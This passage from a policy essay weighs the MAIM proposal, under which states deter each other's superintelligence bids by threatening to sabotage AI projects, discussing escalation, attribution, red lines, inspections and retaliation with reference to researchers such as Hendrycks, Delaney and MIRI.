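The same questions divide the supporters and critics of MAIM, the proposal that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that sabotage could grow into a wider war and suggest ways to prevent it. Rivals should make their escalation ladders clear in advance, so that neither mistakes an attack on an AI project for something larger. They should build big AI data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. They should allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was creating a dangerous new model. They should also agree not to fortify their sites, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses by treaty in 1972.

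Putting sites in remote places is the simplest of these ideas. If a strike kills fewer people, the public will probably demand less in return, as the railway experiments suggest. Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says the sites should also be away from important military and civilian infrastructure. But a leader may find it easier to order a strike on an empty desert than on a suburb. Distance also doesn't protect a hospital that depends on the servers, so the idea works better for AI training than for ordinary cloud services.

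A declared escalation ladder would help only if the other government accepted the order of its rungs. It would also have to cover the owner's replies, which the published version leaves out, so that both sides knew which replies would end the exchange.

#### Retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks the features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, its source is clear, and the victim's surviving weapons can almost certainly devastate the attacker. The victim of an attack on an AI project, however, might not notice it, might not know who did it, and might fail to stop the rival's project in return. Wildeford and Delaney also point out that sabotage can itself be deterred. China, for example, might leave an American project alone for fear of the American response.

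Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this objection judges MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's project because the project was an imminent threat, without waiting to be attacked. In their view, the deterrent doesn't require attribution either, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if no one can identify the saboteur.

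Their reply soundly explains how MAIM might discourage a government from starting a project, but it doesn't settle what the owner will do after the sabotage. Containing the exchange depends on attribution, even though a saboteur can do without it. The owner still has its armed forces, and if it can't tell who was responsible, it may strike the wrong country or several suspects.

Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If China expected this, he gives a 60% chance that it would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they leave a 40% chance that the United States would not back down after an attack it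 was fully able to answer.

#### Red lines

A state that makes a threat has to make clear what the other side must avoid. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern this red line. Nobody should be able to take the forbidden action without crossing the line, and the threatening state must be able to monitor the line and explain it. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. MIRI objects that this leaves very little time to react, and that progress towards it comes in small steps, none of which seems to justify a missile strike.

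The plan for inspections is also circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to open its data centers to inspectors, but without inspections a state may not know when the rival has crossed the line, so it can't make the threat precise. MIRI thinks states might have to get around this by threatening assets that have nothing to do with dangerous AI, which would widen the dispute before any sabotage happened.

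Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. They also defend vague red lines. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken the grid down. Delaney makes a similar point about Russia, which doesn't know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. That uncertainty probably makes Russia more careful.

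These examples support ambiguity about which acts would trigger punishment. They are less useful for ending a fight that has already started, when the owner of a damaged data center needs to know what the saboteur wants. The owner can weigh whether to agree to a demand to cancel one training run, but if the saboteur might want all advanced AI work to end, the owner can't tell whether any concession would be enough.

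Hendrycks and Khoja say that in the worst case an early escalation would itself show a rival that it had crossed a line. That works for an open cyberattack but works badly for the covert sabotage lower on their ladder because, as the original MAIM paper observes, training runs are unpredictable enough to give an attacker cover. Engineers who blame a software bug will not realize they are being warned. The saboteur would also have to send a private message, giving up some of the secrecy that made covert action attractive.

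Even with a clear red line, a state could still hit a site by mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a state that wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced model at a particular data center, fires missiles at the site, and risks nuclear escalation. Spies can find a large building and its power supply more easily than they can learn what the chips inside are doing. Inspections would help most with this problem, if the rival allowed them.

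#### A threat big enough to work

MAIM's critics also doubt that losing a project is enough of a punishment. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses about as much by stopping a project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

Sabotage might well fail. MIRI notes that developers can restore an earlier saved version of a damaged model, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis took part in, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret and continued developing AI more slowly. He had not seen even unrestricted cyberattacks or missile strikes halt AI development.

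The exercises are few and informal, but they suggest that covert sabotage may be fairly easy to contain because it achieves so little. MIRI expects that a state trying to stop a determined rival would have to threaten the rival's other assets or threaten general hostilities. That would move MAIM from denial to punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that partial success is still useful. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, might choose safer research methods, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored one warning after another. This is a reasonable case for delay, but it doesn't answer the objection about escalation, because if a rival has ignored every warning, the next threat must be larger.

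Nobody knows how large a risk a frightened government would take. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that adversaries could decide that protecting their sovereignty is worth risking nuclear war. Either could be right, depending on how certain the leaders were about what a rival's AI would do. A government that saw a 10% chance of domination would choose differently from one that expected it within months.

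#### Threatening massive retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney describe another option for the United States, which is to harden its data centers, make its AI work hard to observe, and commit in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who attacks a project. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination.

A commitment to massive retaliation might deter an open missile attack from a known state better than a promise of equal damage. But it works poorly once deterrence has failed, because an enemy that has suffered the full punishment for one strike has little reason to refrain from a second. A president who had made this commitment might also have to carry it out on doubtful evidence or in response to minor sabotage. In the first Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, the program that retaliated forever after a single defection scored lowest of all those that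 never defected first.

Hardening and spreading data centers is a more useful part of the policy. It conflicts with the MAIM proposal, which would leave them exposed because a rival might see concrete and tunnels as preparation for a bid for dominance. But a state that can lose one site and carry on can more easily hold back from retaliating. Spreading sites out without keeping them secret would preserve most of this benefit and alarm a rival less.

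Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM better when they argue that many objections to it are really objections to the race to superintelligence. States would spy on, fear and perhaps attack each other's projects even if nobody had proposed the theory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise expects a race to increase the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait becomes a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater nuclear risk. They also expect any deterrence by sabotage to be temporary, because better algorithms and distributed training will eventually allow advanced AI work without a few huge data centers that a rival could threaten.
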